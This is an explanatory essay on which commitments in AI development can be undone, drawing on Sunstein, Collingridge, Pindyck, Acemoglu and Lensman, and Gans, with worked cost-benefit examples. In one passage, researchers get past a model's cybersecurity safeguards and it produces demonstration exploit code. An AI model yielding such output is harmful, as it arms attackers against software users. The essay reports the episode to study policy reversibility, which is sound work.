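# Which commitments in AI development are irreversible, and on what timescales

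## How to measure whether a commitment can be undone

A commitment is a step that makes some later choices impossible or more expensive. Companies and governments that build, buy and regulate artificial intelligence (AI) make commitments that bind them, and often everyone else, for very different lengths of time. A company can switch off a product feature in an afternoon, but it cannot call back a file that strangers in many countries have copied. Whoever decides which precautions must come early and which can wait for better information needs a way to judge how far people could later undo each commitment.

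An episode from June 2026 illustrates the difference. On June 9 the US company Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, one of the most capable AI models of its time. Amazon researchers found a way around some of its cybersecurity safeguards, and on June 12 the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for every user, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026). It restored the model on July 1 with an extra filter.

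Anthropic could do this because its users reached the model through online services and never held its weights, the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model. Anyone who has a copy of the weights can run the model. Suppose Anthropic had published them on June 9, making Fable 5 an open-weight model, which anyone could download. The June 12 order could have stopped further downloads from Anthropic, but every existing copy would have kept working. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that open-weight models "cannot be recalled once released" and that their safeguards are easier to remove.

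### Two meanings of "irreversible"

"Irreversible" needs a definition because every act is irreversible under a narrow enough description, and the word then doesn't distinguish one act from another. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008), gives the example of a man who plays tennis instead of working and can never get that afternoon back. A five-year delay in drilling for oil is also a permanent loss, since nobody will have that oil during those five years. Sunstein argues that people who worry about irreversible harm have one of two more specific ideas in mind.

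One kind of irreversibility is the loss of flexibility. Sunstein takes the standard case from the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who imagined officials choosing whether to preserve a virgin redwood forest or open it to clear-cutting, without yet knowing what either course is worth. Clear-cutting can't be undone, but if the officials preserve the forest, they can still choose either course next year, when they may know more. Preservation therefore has an option value on top of the forest's ordinary benefits, which is the value of keeping the choice open until more information comes in. Fisher later wrote that option value exists only when the decision-maker is uncertain about costs and benefits, expects to become less uncertain over time, and faces at least one irreversible alternative. Its size depends on the odds, the stakes and the speed of learning.

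The other meaning is the loss of something that nothing can replace. People who mourn an extinct species do not think of it as lost money, and an artificial watercourse would not make up for a wild river. Sunstein notes that "irreplaceable" does not mean "infinitely valuable", since people regularly trade unique goods against other things, and he concedes that this conception yields no particular rule for action. Decision-makers can still use it to avoid treating such a loss as just another monetary cost.

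Sunstein matches option value to climate change and irreplaceable loss to extinction. His later article *Irreversibility* (2010) applies both ideas to public health, including the overuse of antibiotics. In AI, option value suits spending on data centers, economic dependence on AI and reliance on one technical approach, because money and time could restore much of what people gave up in each case. Irreplaceable loss suits human extinction and disempowerment, a lasting loss of people's ability to steer their societies. After either of those, nobody could use an option that had been kept open. Released weights are harder to classify. The release is permanent, but it removes only the choice to withhold the file, which is a loss of option value, unless somebody uses the file to cause an irreplaceable loss.

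### Four measures

No sharp line divides the reversible from the irreversible. Sunstein suggests a continuum, on which the useful question is what restoration would cost; people can bring back even a lost forest, at a price. Four measures serve to place a commitment on it:

- *Closing date*: the time after which nobody can avoid the commitment or undo it cheaply.
- *Reversal time*: how long it takes to undo the commitment once someone decides to.
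- *Reversal cost*: what the undoing itself consumes, in money, labor and interrupted service.
- *Unrecoverable share*: the part of the loss that remains after every feasible effort to undo it.

Sunstein mentions office computers as a purchase that is only partly reversible. An example with invented figures illustrates the difference between the last two measures, reversal cost and unrecoverable share. A firm buys computers for $1 million, changes its mind, and pays a broker $20,000 to resell them for $400,000. Its reversal cost is the broker's $20,000 fee. The $600,000 of the purchase price that it cannot get back is a sunk cost, so the unrecoverable share is 60 percent.

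The launch of Fable 5 is a simple case for trying all four measures. Anthropic could avoid the launch until June 9. Because it kept the weights, the closing date for withdrawing the model easily had not passed on June 12, though it would have drawn nearer as customers built their work around the model. Reversal time was short because the order took effect immediately. Financial Express' *Fable 5 is back* quotes Anthropic as saying that this was why it cut off everyone at once. The reversal cost was nearly three weeks without the model for all users, including the Americans whom the order did not cover. The unrecoverable share consists of whatever people had done with the model in its first three days. In one test the bypass produced demonstration code for exploiting a software flaw, and anyone who had saved such code would still have it. Anthropic maintains that other models could produce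 much the same, which would make this share small, but it had an obvious interest in that conclusion.

If the same launch had included published weights, the closing date would have fallen at about the first download by a stranger. The reversal time would be infinite, no amount of money could buy back the copies, and the unrecoverable share would approach all the harm the model could do.

Reversal time is counted from the decision to act, so it can make a commitment look easier to undo than it is. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) quotes David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, who considered a decision easy to correct only if people can also discover the mistake "quickly and cheaply". For Fable 5, discovery and decision together took three days, because outside researchers were looking and a government was willing to act on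 what they found. If a harm takes five years to show, a reversal time of one month means five years and one month of harm. The review date, when the decision-maker can next change course on new information, matters for the same reason. A precaution can safely wait until then only if the closing date is later.

### Who is able to undo it

An engineer's estimate of reversal time is usually too short because it leaves out the people and institutions that would have to act. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of how institutions keep the ability to revise their use of AI, describes a hospital whose oversight committee has full authority to suspend an AI system. But the hospital has no safe way to deliver the service without the system, so suspending it would harm patients. To suspend it safely, the hospital would need a tested fallback, staff who still know the work, and interfaces that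 let it move to another supplier. All of these reduce efficiency in the short term, and the hospital has to pay for them before it knows whether it will need them.

Commercial and political obstacles work similarly. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling describe several that Collingridge identified. Competition between firms or states can narrow to a race along one path, leaving nobody to explore others. Established interests shield a favored technology from criticism, often with the help of experts they commission. Very large installations with long lead times are inherently slow and expensive to correct. In an environmental case that Sunstein discusses, the American judge Stephen Breyer pointed to another obstacle, a deep-rooted instinct "not to tear down projects once they are built". He thought courts should weigh this instinct before construction starts, while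 an injunction can still preserve a real choice.

The time needed to reverse a commitment also depends on whether it is measured for the developer or for society, and a figure means little without specifying which. Anthropic undid its own release within days. But according to The Tech Portal, the company's internal tests found that two rival models, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software flaws and write similar demonstration exploits. If those tests were sound, the suspension reversed Anthropic's act but left society about as exposed as before. Similarly, when a developer deletes an open-weight model from its website, existing copies continue to circulate. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls the misuse of open-weight models a shared international interest because the risks spread across borders and irreversibly once the weights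 are released.

### The Collingridge dilemma

All four measures are forecasts, and Collingridge's best-known argument explains why good forecasts tend to come late. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he observed that a young technology is easy to change, but nobody yet knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow". His example was the automobile. In 1908 a government could easily have altered the design and use of cars, but it could not have foreseen leaded gasoline, smog or the way cities would grow around the car. Later generations could see all of this, but by then they had roads, suburbs and industries that depended on cars as they were. Collingridge called this process entrenchment, in which other technologies adjust to the first one, so that changing it means changing them too.

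The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls much the same problem in AI the "evidence dilemma". Capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect. Policymakers who act early may choose useless or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected.

*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge did not think the dilemma made control hopeless. Because prediction fails, he advised choosing courses that are easy to correct, with low fixed costs, many small units instead of a few huge ones, and several technical options kept open at once. Croy found a gap in this advice. Flexibility costs money, and somebody has to decide how much of it to buy. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring it either, so a decision-maker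 who truly knows nothing has no reason to prefer the flexible course. Croy argues more modestly that some of the alternatives under development should always be easy to correct, and that the case for any one path grows stronger as predictions improve. That standard is about right for the four measures, which need rough foresight of a kind that is available for several AI commitments.

The historical record is also more encouraging than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article covering some forty years of regulation, finds that industrial democracies brought many pollutants under control and made flying and civilian nuclear power far safer than critics of the 1970s expected. Regulators often started late and caught up. They could do so with pollution because new machines still emitted familiar substances whose behavior chemists understood. In aviation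 and nuclear power, a fairly small number of competent operators could build in layers of protection. For pollution, the article counts catching up as success only where the delay causes no sudden collapse or irreversible change in the environment. It also lists "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities" among the hard cases, a description that fits general-purpose AI fairly well.

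### The commitments, and two errors in judging them

One more term belongs here. Training compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training a model; developers get it from specialized chips in large data centers, and so it ties the progress of AI to physical construction. The commitments that matter most for the timing of precautions are these:

| Commitment | What undoing it would take |
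|---|---|
| Catastrophe or loss of human control | Survivors able to rebuild, or people able to take decisions back |
| Release of model weights | Deletion of every copy |
| Spread of know-how | People everywhere ceasing to use what they have learned |
| Data centers and chips | Reuse, resale or closure of buildings, power supply and hardware |
| Economic dependence | Staff and procedures that can do the work without AI |
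| The industry's political power | Legislators able to act against the companies' opposition |
| Reliance on one technical approach | Money, people and tools for an alternative |
| Precautions that are themselves hard to undo | Repeal of the rule, or recovery of what it prevented |

The size of a loss and its permanence are separate properties, though people who go through such a list are apt to assume that the largest items are the irreversible ones. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, Sunstein notes, but nobody proposes special precautions against it. A ruined forest is a large loss that people can sometimes repair. A data center may cost billions and still have resale value, whereas uploading a file of model weights costs almost nothing and no one can undo it. In Sunstein's account, permanence makes a harm worse only if the harm is already serious. An assessment therefore needs separate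 estimates of how bad a loss would be and how much of it would last.

A change that happens gradually can still be irreversible. Greenhouse gases build up over decades, with no single day on which the damage occurs, and some stay in the atmosphere for centuries. Concentrations can keep rising even while yearly emissions fall. Because each year looks much like the last, people may choose to wait and learn more before acting. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) warns that in tightly connected systems, an intervention made with better information may come too late to work. The last chance to reverse a slow commitment can pass without any event to mark it. Sunstein allows that waiting is sensible where delay does little harm, but we can't infer that delay does little harm just because a change is slow.

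## Calculating whether to act now or wait

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis compares adopting a precaution today with never adopting it, which leaves out the option of waiting for more information before deciding. Environmental economists have tried since the 1970s to calculate what that option is worth. Their results confirm that irreversible harm can justify acting early, but not in every case, and whether it does often depends on a few numbers.

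### The value of deciding later

Suppose, with invented figures, that clearing a forest would bring in $50 million. Left standing, the forest would be worth either $20 million or $70 million, with equal odds, and officials will learn which in a year. Preservation is worth $45 million on average, so an analyst who compares averages would clear the forest now. But officials could also wait a year, and clearing it then would cost them $3 million in delayed profit. If the forest turns out to be worth $20 million, they clear it and get $47 million. If it turns out to be worth $70 million, they keep it. Waiting is worth $58.5 million on average, $8.5 million more than clearing now.

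*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and work by the economist Claude Henry in the same year established the general result. Option value always requires uncertainty, irreversibility and the prospect of learning. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) adds the condition that either the choice is all-or-nothing or each further unit adds the same benefit as the last. When all these conditions hold, a decision-maker does best to delay the investment, even at some cost. The option value in such a case, which the OECD calls quasi-option value, doesn't depend on aversion to risk, since the forest calculation used only averages.

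In the forest case, waiting protects the forest, because the trees remain standing while officials decide. But a government that waits to regulate pollution lets the pollution continue, and the precaution of regulating may itself be irreversible.

### Two irreversibilities that pull in opposite directions

A power company that installs equipment to clean its exhaust can't recover the money if the pollutant later proves harmless. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, treats this sunk cost as a reason to wait. But the damage from pollution may also be permanent, in which case early adoption brings what Pindyck calls a "sunk benefit", a lasting gain that later adoption can't supply. Analysts will recommend some policies too early if they ignore the sunk cost, and some too late if they ignore the sunk benefit.

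We therefore can't decide whether to act now or wait just by knowing that something is irreversible. We have to compare the two effects, which we can do with a pocket calculator in Pindyck's simplest model.

### A worked example

*Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) describes a government that can adopt a policy today that permanently ends all emissions of a pollutant, or wait ten years and then decide. Each ton of the pollutant in the environment now does $20 of damage a year. After ten years, that figure will change to either $10 or $30, with equal odds, and stay there.

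| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| K | Cost of the policy, all of it sunk | $2 billion |
| E | Yearly emissions without the policy | 300,000 tons |
| β | Share of emissions that enters the environment | 1 |
| δ | Share of the accumulated pollutant that decays each year | 2% |
| r | Discount rate, by which future dollars count for less than present ones | 4% a year |
| T | Length of the wait | 10 years |
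| θ₀ | Yearly damage per ton today | $20 |
| θL | Yearly damage per ton after the wait, if the news is good | $10 |
| θH | Yearly damage per ton after the wait, if the news is bad | $30 |

A ton emitted today does θ₀ of damage a year, which shrinks with decay and discounting, so the total present value of the damage is θ₀/(r + δ). Emissions that continue forever therefore do damage worth βEθ₀/(r(r + δ)), or $2.5 billion. The policy would prevent all of this damage for $2 billion. In an ordinary analysis, the net gain is $0.5 billion, so the government should apparently act now.

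Now suppose it waits. At year ten the policy is worth its price only if a ton does more than r(r + δ)K/(βE) of damage a year, which is $16. The government will therefore adopt the policy if the figure is $30 and drop it if the figure is $10. Let C stand for what acting now forgoes compared with waiting, and B for what it gains:

C = K(1 − ½e^(−rT))

B = [βEθ₀/(r(r + δ))] × (1 − e^(−rT)) + ½ × [βEθL/(r(r + δ))] × e^(−rT)

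The present value of a dollar ten years from now, e^(−rT), is about 67 cents. C is $1.330 billion because acting now means spending the whole $2 billion for certain, while waiting means a 50% chance of spending it later. B includes $0.824 billion for the damage from ten more years of emissions, including damage from what remains in the environment afterward. The other $0.419 billion reflects the 50% chance that the news is good and the government lets emissions continue forever. B is therefore $1.243 billion, which is $87 million less than C, so waiting is better.

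If the pollutant decays at 1 percent a year instead of 2, C does not change, but B rises to $1.492 billion and acting now becomes the better choice, by $162 million. A government that can't estimate the decay rate to within one percentage point therefore could not use this calculation to decide whether to act now or wait, even if every other figure were exact.

The original $87 million margin in favor of waiting is, apart from rounding, the value of the news minus the loss from delay. If no news were coming, waiting ten years would only postpone a $0.5 billion gain, at a loss of about $165 million. The news is worth about $251 million because it gives the government an even chance of avoiding a mistake ten years from now, that of spending $2 billion to prevent damage that, at $10 a ton, comes to only $1.25 billion.

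### The "good news principle"

In this model, greater uncertainty about a lasting harm weakens the case for early action. Pindyck widens the two possible outcomes from $10 and $30 to $0 and $40, keeping the average at $20. B falls to $0.824 billion, and the advantage of waiting grows to $506 million. Even with 1 percent decay, waiting is now better by $341 million.

Pindyck calls this a "good news principle", after economist Ben Bernanke's similar result about business investment. If the news is bad, the government adopts the policy at year ten anyway, so emissions are zero from then on whether or not it acted early. If the news is good, a government that acted early has spent $2 billion on a pollutant that does little harm, and the less harm the pollutant does, the more the government regrets the decision.

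The principle depends on several assumptions, the first of which is that the average stays fixed. If the bad outcome worsens from $30 to $36 and every other figure stays the same, the tons that accumulate during the wait do more expected damage, B rises to about $1.334 billion, and acting now comes out slightly ahead. Uncertainty favors waiting only when a worse bad outcome comes with a correspondingly better good one. Someone who learns of a new danger without a matching reason for optimism can't use the principle to justify delay.

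Pindyck's formula also requires that the policy work as well in ten years as it does today, at the same cost. Damage in his model grows in proportion to the stock of pollutant, with no threshold that society might cross while waiting. The information must arrive on time, settle the question, and come whether or not the government acts. If people learn about a harm mainly by trying to control it, the formula overstates the value of waiting.

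Pindyck gets a similar result when uncertainty never ends. In his 1998 model, the damage per ton drifts randomly, and the government adopts the policy once the damage reaches the ordinary break-even level multiplied by γ/(γ − 1), where γ is always above 1 and falls as uncertainty grows. With a 4 percent discount rate, no upward trend and yearly swings of about 20 percent, γ is 2, so the benefits must be twice the costs before adoption makes sense. With swings of 40 percent, they must be almost four times as large as the costs.

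These ratios are less general than they look. *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Design* (Pommeret and Prieur, 2009) points out that the permanence of the damage creates no option value of its own in Pindyck's continuous-time models. The models value the government's option to adopt the policy later, but they don't treat pollution as using up an option.

### Cheap and recoverable precautions

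In a variation on the ten-year example, the government can cancel the policy at year ten and recover a fraction φ of its cost. If φ is below 0.625, the right to cancel is worthless, because the government would rather keep a policy it regrets than recover so little. At 0.9, acting now forgoes $0.726 billion and gains $0.824 billion, so it is better than waiting. The break-even fraction is about 0.75. Acting now can therefore be better when most of a precaution's cost is recoverable, even if waiting would be better for a permanent precaution. A law that is hard to repeal would count as permanent here.

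In the other variation, the government can choose how much to cut, and each ton costs more to eliminate than the last. If the first ton costs $4,000, the best immediate policy is to cut 108,333 of the 300,000 tons, but waiting is still better by $68 million. If the first ton costs $1,000, acting now is better by $76 million.

Even in the $4,000 case, the government should make part of the cut immediately. It would cut 4,167 tons after good news at year ten and far more after bad news, so it gains nothing by delaying the first 4,167 tons. Pindyck's model doesn't let the government make a small cut now and a larger one later, but that combination would do at least as well as choosing a single date for the whole cut. The decision to act or wait should be made separately for each part of a precaution.

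### What the climate models found

In *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (1996), the economist Charles Kolstad asked which of the two irreversibilities matters more for greenhouse gases. They conflict because a society that expects to learn more may want either to emit less today, to avoid environmental damage it can't undo, or to invest less in pollution control, to avoid buying equipment it may not need. Pindyck reports that Kolstad had found in an earlier model that faster learning lowers early emissions if none of the cost of pollution control is sunk. If some of the cost is sunk, faster learning can raise or lower them.

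Kolstad then quantified the conflict in a simulation of the climate and the economy, *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* (1996). The accumulation of greenhouse gases had no significant effect of this kind on early policy, and the sunk cost of abatement had a small one. Kolstad also suggests that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one. Dijkstra and van Soest (2003), in *Environmental Uncertainty and Irreversible Investments in Abatement Technology*, read the simulation results as suggesting that only the irreversibility of abatement investment need concern policymakers.

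Pommeret and Prieur trace the finding to how Kolstad represents irreversibility, as a rule that emissions can't fall below zero. The rule would matter if people later wanted to remove greenhouse gases from the air faster than nature does. In the simulation they never want to, so the rule has no effect, but this does not mean that climate damage is reversible. Irreversibility in this sense affects the timing of a decision only if somebody might later want to reverse the change. People might well want to if the harm were different or the range of outcomes were worse.

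Kolstad counts abatement equipment as sunk if it lasts a long time. Narain and Fisher (2000), in *The Optimal Control of a Stock Pollutant with Sunk Capital*, object that durable equipment may still be easy to convert to another use, and that policymakers care about the cost of conversion. Using their own definitions, they reach nearly the opposite conclusion, that a more persistent pollutant calls for more long-run investment in abatement, while the difficulty of converting the equipment makes no difference. However, their model doesn't include learning, so it can't be used to estimate the value of waiting for information.

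Later studies still disagree. Pommeret and Prieur report that a later simulation by Fisher and Narain agreed with Kolstad that uncertainty and irreversibility call for weaker controls. In Pommeret and Prieur's own model, the two irreversibilities together justify more pollution when abatement is cheap, and less when it is expensive, than if neither existed. The version they fitted to climate figures supports less pollution. Because the results are so sensitive to definitions, Kolstad's simulation is better evidence about the climate models of the 1990s than about irreversible harm in general.

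### Whether the prospect of learning justifies early precaution

Arrow, Fisher and Henry seem to imply that a society should take more precautions today if it expects scientists to clarify a risk later, so as to keep its options open. In 1980 the economist Larry Epstein gave a more general test, based on how the future value of one more unit of today's emissions varies with people's beliefs about the danger. News pushes those beliefs toward the extremes. If the average value at those extremes is always lower than the value at the average belief, the prospect of news should reduce emissions today, and if it is always higher, it should raise them.

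Ulph and Ulph (1997) show in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning* that even the simplest model of global warming meets neither of Epstein's conditions, so his test can't determine whether the prospect of learning calls for more or less abatement now. They derive a sufficient condition for it to call for more. But in a working-paper version, they adapted an empirical model of warming and found that for most parameter values, current abatement should be lower if better information is on the way.

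Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, trace the ambiguity to attitudes toward risk. In their model, people consume a product that may turn out to be toxic, and the damage depends on their total consumption. The prospect of better information has two opposing effects. People expect to be better off because they can adjust their later consumption to the true danger, so they worry less and consume more today. But the news may be very good or very bad, which makes their future more variable, and prudent people respond by consuming less today.

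Which effect is stronger depends on the utility function v, which gives the satisfaction people get from consumption. Absolute risk aversion, A = −v″/v′, measures how strongly people dislike risk. Absolute prudence, P = −v‴/v″, measures how much more they save when the future becomes riskier. Better information reduces early consumption only if P is at least 2A. In the most common family of utility functions, a single number R, called relative risk aversion, measures how strongly people dislike risks proportional to their consumption. At consumption level c, A is R/c and P is (R + 1)/c, so the condition becomes R ≤ 1.

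A person with R equal to 1 is indifferent to an even bet between doubling and halving their consumption, and anyone with a higher R refuses it. So in this model, people cautious enough to refuse the bet should take fewer early precautions when they expect to learn more. Gollier and colleagues note that econometric estimates of R run from 0.1 to 100, which leaves open whether people should take fewer precautions in practice.

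Irreversibility adds another effect, which on its own always favors precaution. Gollier and colleagues calculated examples in which nobody can remove the toxic product once it has accumulated. With R at 0.5, moving from no information to the highest level they considered cut early consumption from 10 to 4 without this constraint, and from 10 to less than 2 with it. With R at 1, learning made no difference until the information was good enough for the constraint to matter, and then early consumption fell. With R at 2, the effects opposed each other, and the change in early consumption reversed direction as information improved.

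Narain and colleagues think this literature understates the case for flexibility. They argue that the conditions Gollier and colleagues give are sufficient but not necessary, so early caution can still be right where those conditions fail. In a later chapter, Gollier and Treich still judge that the rule "more uncertainty, more flexibility" has a weak economic basis, because effects other than irreversibility intervene. On either view, the promise of future research is not a sufficient reason to act early or to wait.

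### When the damage can end all later decisions

All the calculations so far assume that somebody will be there to use the information. Narain and Fisher drop that assumption. In their model, a catastrophe has probability p of occurring in any year, and utility is zero forever afterward.

If nothing people do affects p, the yearly chance of catastrophe, it has the same effect as raising the discount rate from r to r + p. People should then invest less in the long term, since they may not live to benefit. Suppose Pindyck's example also included a 2 percent yearly chance of a catastrophe that the policy can't influence. The present value of the damage the policy prevents would fall from $2.5 billion to $1.25 billion, which is less than the policy's $2 billion cost even before considering the option to wait.

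The calculation changes when p depends on the pollution itself. Each additional ton then does its ordinary damage and also raises the yearly chance of losing the whole future. The added expected loss is the value of that future multiplied by the increase in p. Narain and Fisher find that a more persistent pollutant still calls for more abatement, as long as persistence doesn't raise the probability of catastrophe too steeply. If it does, the optimal policy in their model can be to consume more today instead of waiting for "a tomorrow that may never come". This result comes from modelling a single agent who discounts a future she expects to lose. Few people would accept it as a guide for a government, which answers to citizens who will be alive later.

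A catastrophe of this kind also undermines the good news principle. Pindyck could ignore the bad outcome because the government adopts the policy at year ten if the news is bad. If the bad outcome can happen during the wait and end the government's ability to respond, the calculation must include the full loss. In the original example, waiting was worth $87 million more than acting now. Suppose the policy would also remove a one-in-a-thousand chance of a loss worth $100 billion in present value during those ten years. Waiting would then add an expected loss of $100 million, so acting now would be better.

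## Applying the calculation to the adoption of AI

Economists have recently used similar reasoning to work out how fast society should adopt AI. In the pollution examples, the government was choosing when to stop a harm already under way, whereas with AI, society is choosing how widely to use a technology whose harms are still uncertain. Pindyck's comparison between acting now and waiting still applies, but the answer depends heavily on the chance that adopters can't stop using AI if it proves harmful.

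### The chance of being stuck

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, describe an economy of many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a "disaster". Their examples include mass unemployment, cyberattacks and disinformation that damages democracy. After a disaster, every sector that can return to the old technology does so, but some cannot. Nobody knows beforehand whether a disaster is coming, though each year without one makes it less likely.

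Before any disaster, a sector should use the new technology only if

αQ_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

The values below are invented for illustration.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Q_O | Quality of the old technology, equal to a sector's yearly output with it | 1 |
| Q_N | Quality of the new technology | 1.2 |
| α | How well the new technology suits the sector; yearly output with it is αQ_N | 1 |
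| δ | Damage after a disaster; yearly damage is δQ_N | 2 |
| ρ | Discount rate | 5% a year |
| g_O | Growth rate of the old technology's quality | 1% a year |
| g_N | Growth rate of the new technology's quality | 3% a year |
| μ | Probability that a disaster is coming at all | 10% |
| λ | Yearly chance that it arrives, if it is coming | 10% |
| η | Probability that the sector is stuck when it arrives | To be found |

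The left side is the sector's gain from a year of the new technology, 0.2. The bracket on the right is its loss if a disaster comes and it is stuck with the new technology. It gives up the old technology's output, worth 25 in present value, and suffers damage that exceeds the new technology's output by another 60 in present value. The total loss is 85 times the sector's present yearly output. The chance of a disaster this year is μ times λ, or 1 percent, so the expected loss is 0.85 × η. Adoption is worthwhile only if η is below 0.2/0.85, or about 24 percent.

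If η were zero, the right side would be zero and the sector should adopt immediately, however likely or damaging the disaster. If η were 1, the sector should adopt only if the probability of a coming disaster was below 2.4 percent. The two probabilities enter the formula only as a product, so doubling the chance of being stuck has the same effect as doubling the chance of disaster.

A sector above the limit should delay adoption, but not indefinitely. Suppose η is 50 percent. After four years without a disaster, μ has fallen to about 7 percent and the new technology's advantage over the old one has grown. The sector should adopt at about 4.2 years.

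In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, damage ranges from one to five times output across sectors. They assume a 20 percent probability of disaster, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, and set η at 50 percent. On the best path, full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8 percent. With η at 10 percent and everything else unchanged, the same formula gives about 22 and 34 years. Much of the slowness of adoption in their result therefore comes from the assumption about reversibility.

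Private firms would move faster than this because they bear only part of the damage. In the worked example, a firm that bears half the damage would adopt as long as its chance of being stuck was below 80 percent, while society would want it to stop at 24 percent. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a tax on use can close the gap if the government sets a separate rate for each sector, higher where adoption is harder to reverse. If it can't do that, it can still improve matters by barring the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until the risk has fallen.

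### Why faster progress can call for slower adoption

In this model, faster improvement in a new technology can be a reason to adopt it later. If g_N rises from 3 to 4 percent, the present value of the net damage in a stuck sector doubles from 60 to 120, and the limit on η falls from 24 to 14 percent. A sector with a 20 percent chance of being stuck should therefore adopt now if g_N is 3 percent and wait if it is 4 percent. With η at 50 percent, the wait lengthens from 4.2 years to about 6.6, even though the new technology's advantage also grows faster.

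Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons for adopting a technology more slowly when it improves faster. First, damage is proportional to the technology's capabilities, so faster improvement makes a later disaster worse. Second, when output is growing quickly, most of the technology's value lies far in the future, so a short delay loses little of it. As the growth rate g_N approaches the discount rate, adoption falls to zero.

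The result holds only if the damage is larger than the technology's output. If the damage is smaller, faster growth justifies faster adoption. But any chance that the damage will be large lengthens the best delay, even if the expected damage is small.

The formula is also sensitive to the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate, a small difference between two uncertain numbers. Raising the discount rate from 5 to 6 percent increases the limit on η from 24 to 33 percent. The formula values damage as a multiple of output, which Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge may not suit existential risk.

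### When harm appears only in use

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger at the same rate whether it adopts the technology widely or not at all. They argue that people can gradually recognize many misuses without widespread adoption. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and examines the alternative, in which society discovers harm only through use and so learns nothing by waiting.

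His model has two periods. A planner chooses x₁, the share of possible AI adoption in the first period, and then chooses again in the second. Each unit of adoption brings a benefit b per period and, if AI is harmful, damage d, which is larger than b. AI is harmful with probability μ. If it is, the planner finds out before the second period with probability x₁. The discount factor β is the present value of one unit of benefit in the second period.

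Gans treats reversible and irreversible adoption as separate cases. One formula covers both if η again stands for the chance that adoption is irreversible:

V = x₁(b − μd) + β[b − μd + μx₁(d − b)] − ηβμx₁²(d − b)

The first term is the expected payoff in the first period. The second is the expected payoff in the second period if the planner completes the rollout when no harm has appeared and withdraws AI when harm has appeared. The third subtracts the loss from adoption that the planner wants to withdraw but can't. The planner can also adopt no AI in either period, for a payoff of zero.

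In this example, b = 1, d = 3 and β = 0.9. Without learning, the planner would adopt fully if μ were below one third and otherwise not at all.

If adoption is reversible, η is 0 and V is linear in x₁, so the best choice is full adoption or none. Full adoption gives b − μd + β(1 − μ)b, which is positive as long as μ is below (1 + β)b/(d + βb), which is 1.9/3.9, or about 49 percent. At a 40 percent probability of harm, full adoption loses 0.2 on average in the first period but gains 0.54 in the second, because the first period shows the planner whether to continue.

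If adoption is irreversible, η is 1 and the value of learning becomes βμx₁(1 − x₁)(d − b). It is zero at both ends. With no adoption the planner learns nothing, and with full adoption there is nothing left to hold back. The best x₁ is

x₁ = ½ + (b − μd)/(2βμ(d − b))

This equals 1 when μ is b/((1 + β)d − βb), or 1/4.8, so full adoption is best only when μ is at most about 21 percent. Above that, the best share declines, to 59 percent of full adoption when μ is 30 percent and 41 percent when μ is about 37 percent. At that point the expected payoff is zero, and for any higher probability of harm the planner should adopt nothing.

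| Probability that AI is harmful | Best first-period adoption if reversible | Best first-period adoption if irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 21% | Full | Full |
| 21% to about 37% | Full | Partial, declining to 41% |
| About 37% to 49% | Full | None |
| Above 49% | None | None |

These limits follow from the payoffs, but two of the limits printed in the January 2024 draft do not. The draft's limit for reversible adoption has a minus sign where the payoffs give a plus, which would put it at 90 percent. Its upper limit for partial adoption works out at 42 percent, where the expected payoff is already negative. The abstract of the journal version, Gans (2025), contains the same general conclusions as the draft, but anyone quoting a limit from either version should first check it against the payoffs.

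In this example, a mistake about reversibility can turn an expected gain into an expected loss. At a 40 percent probability of harm, a planner who adopts fully expects to gain 0.34 if adoption is reversible and to lose 0.38 if it is not. For intermediate values of η, full adoption is best when the probability of harm is below about 36 percent, partial adoption is best from there up to about 52 percent, and no adoption is best above that. The best choice therefore depends on how reversible adoption is, even when the planner knows the probability of harm exactly.

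Gans's case for speed also depends on how well use reveals harm. He notes that full adoption always shows whether AI is harmful in his model, though a weaker signal would be enough if it left the planner confident about continuing. If full adoption revealed harm only half the time, the limit for reversible adoption would fall from 49 to about 40 percent. Slow-moving social harms are probably closer to this case, since people may take years to notice them or trace them to AI.

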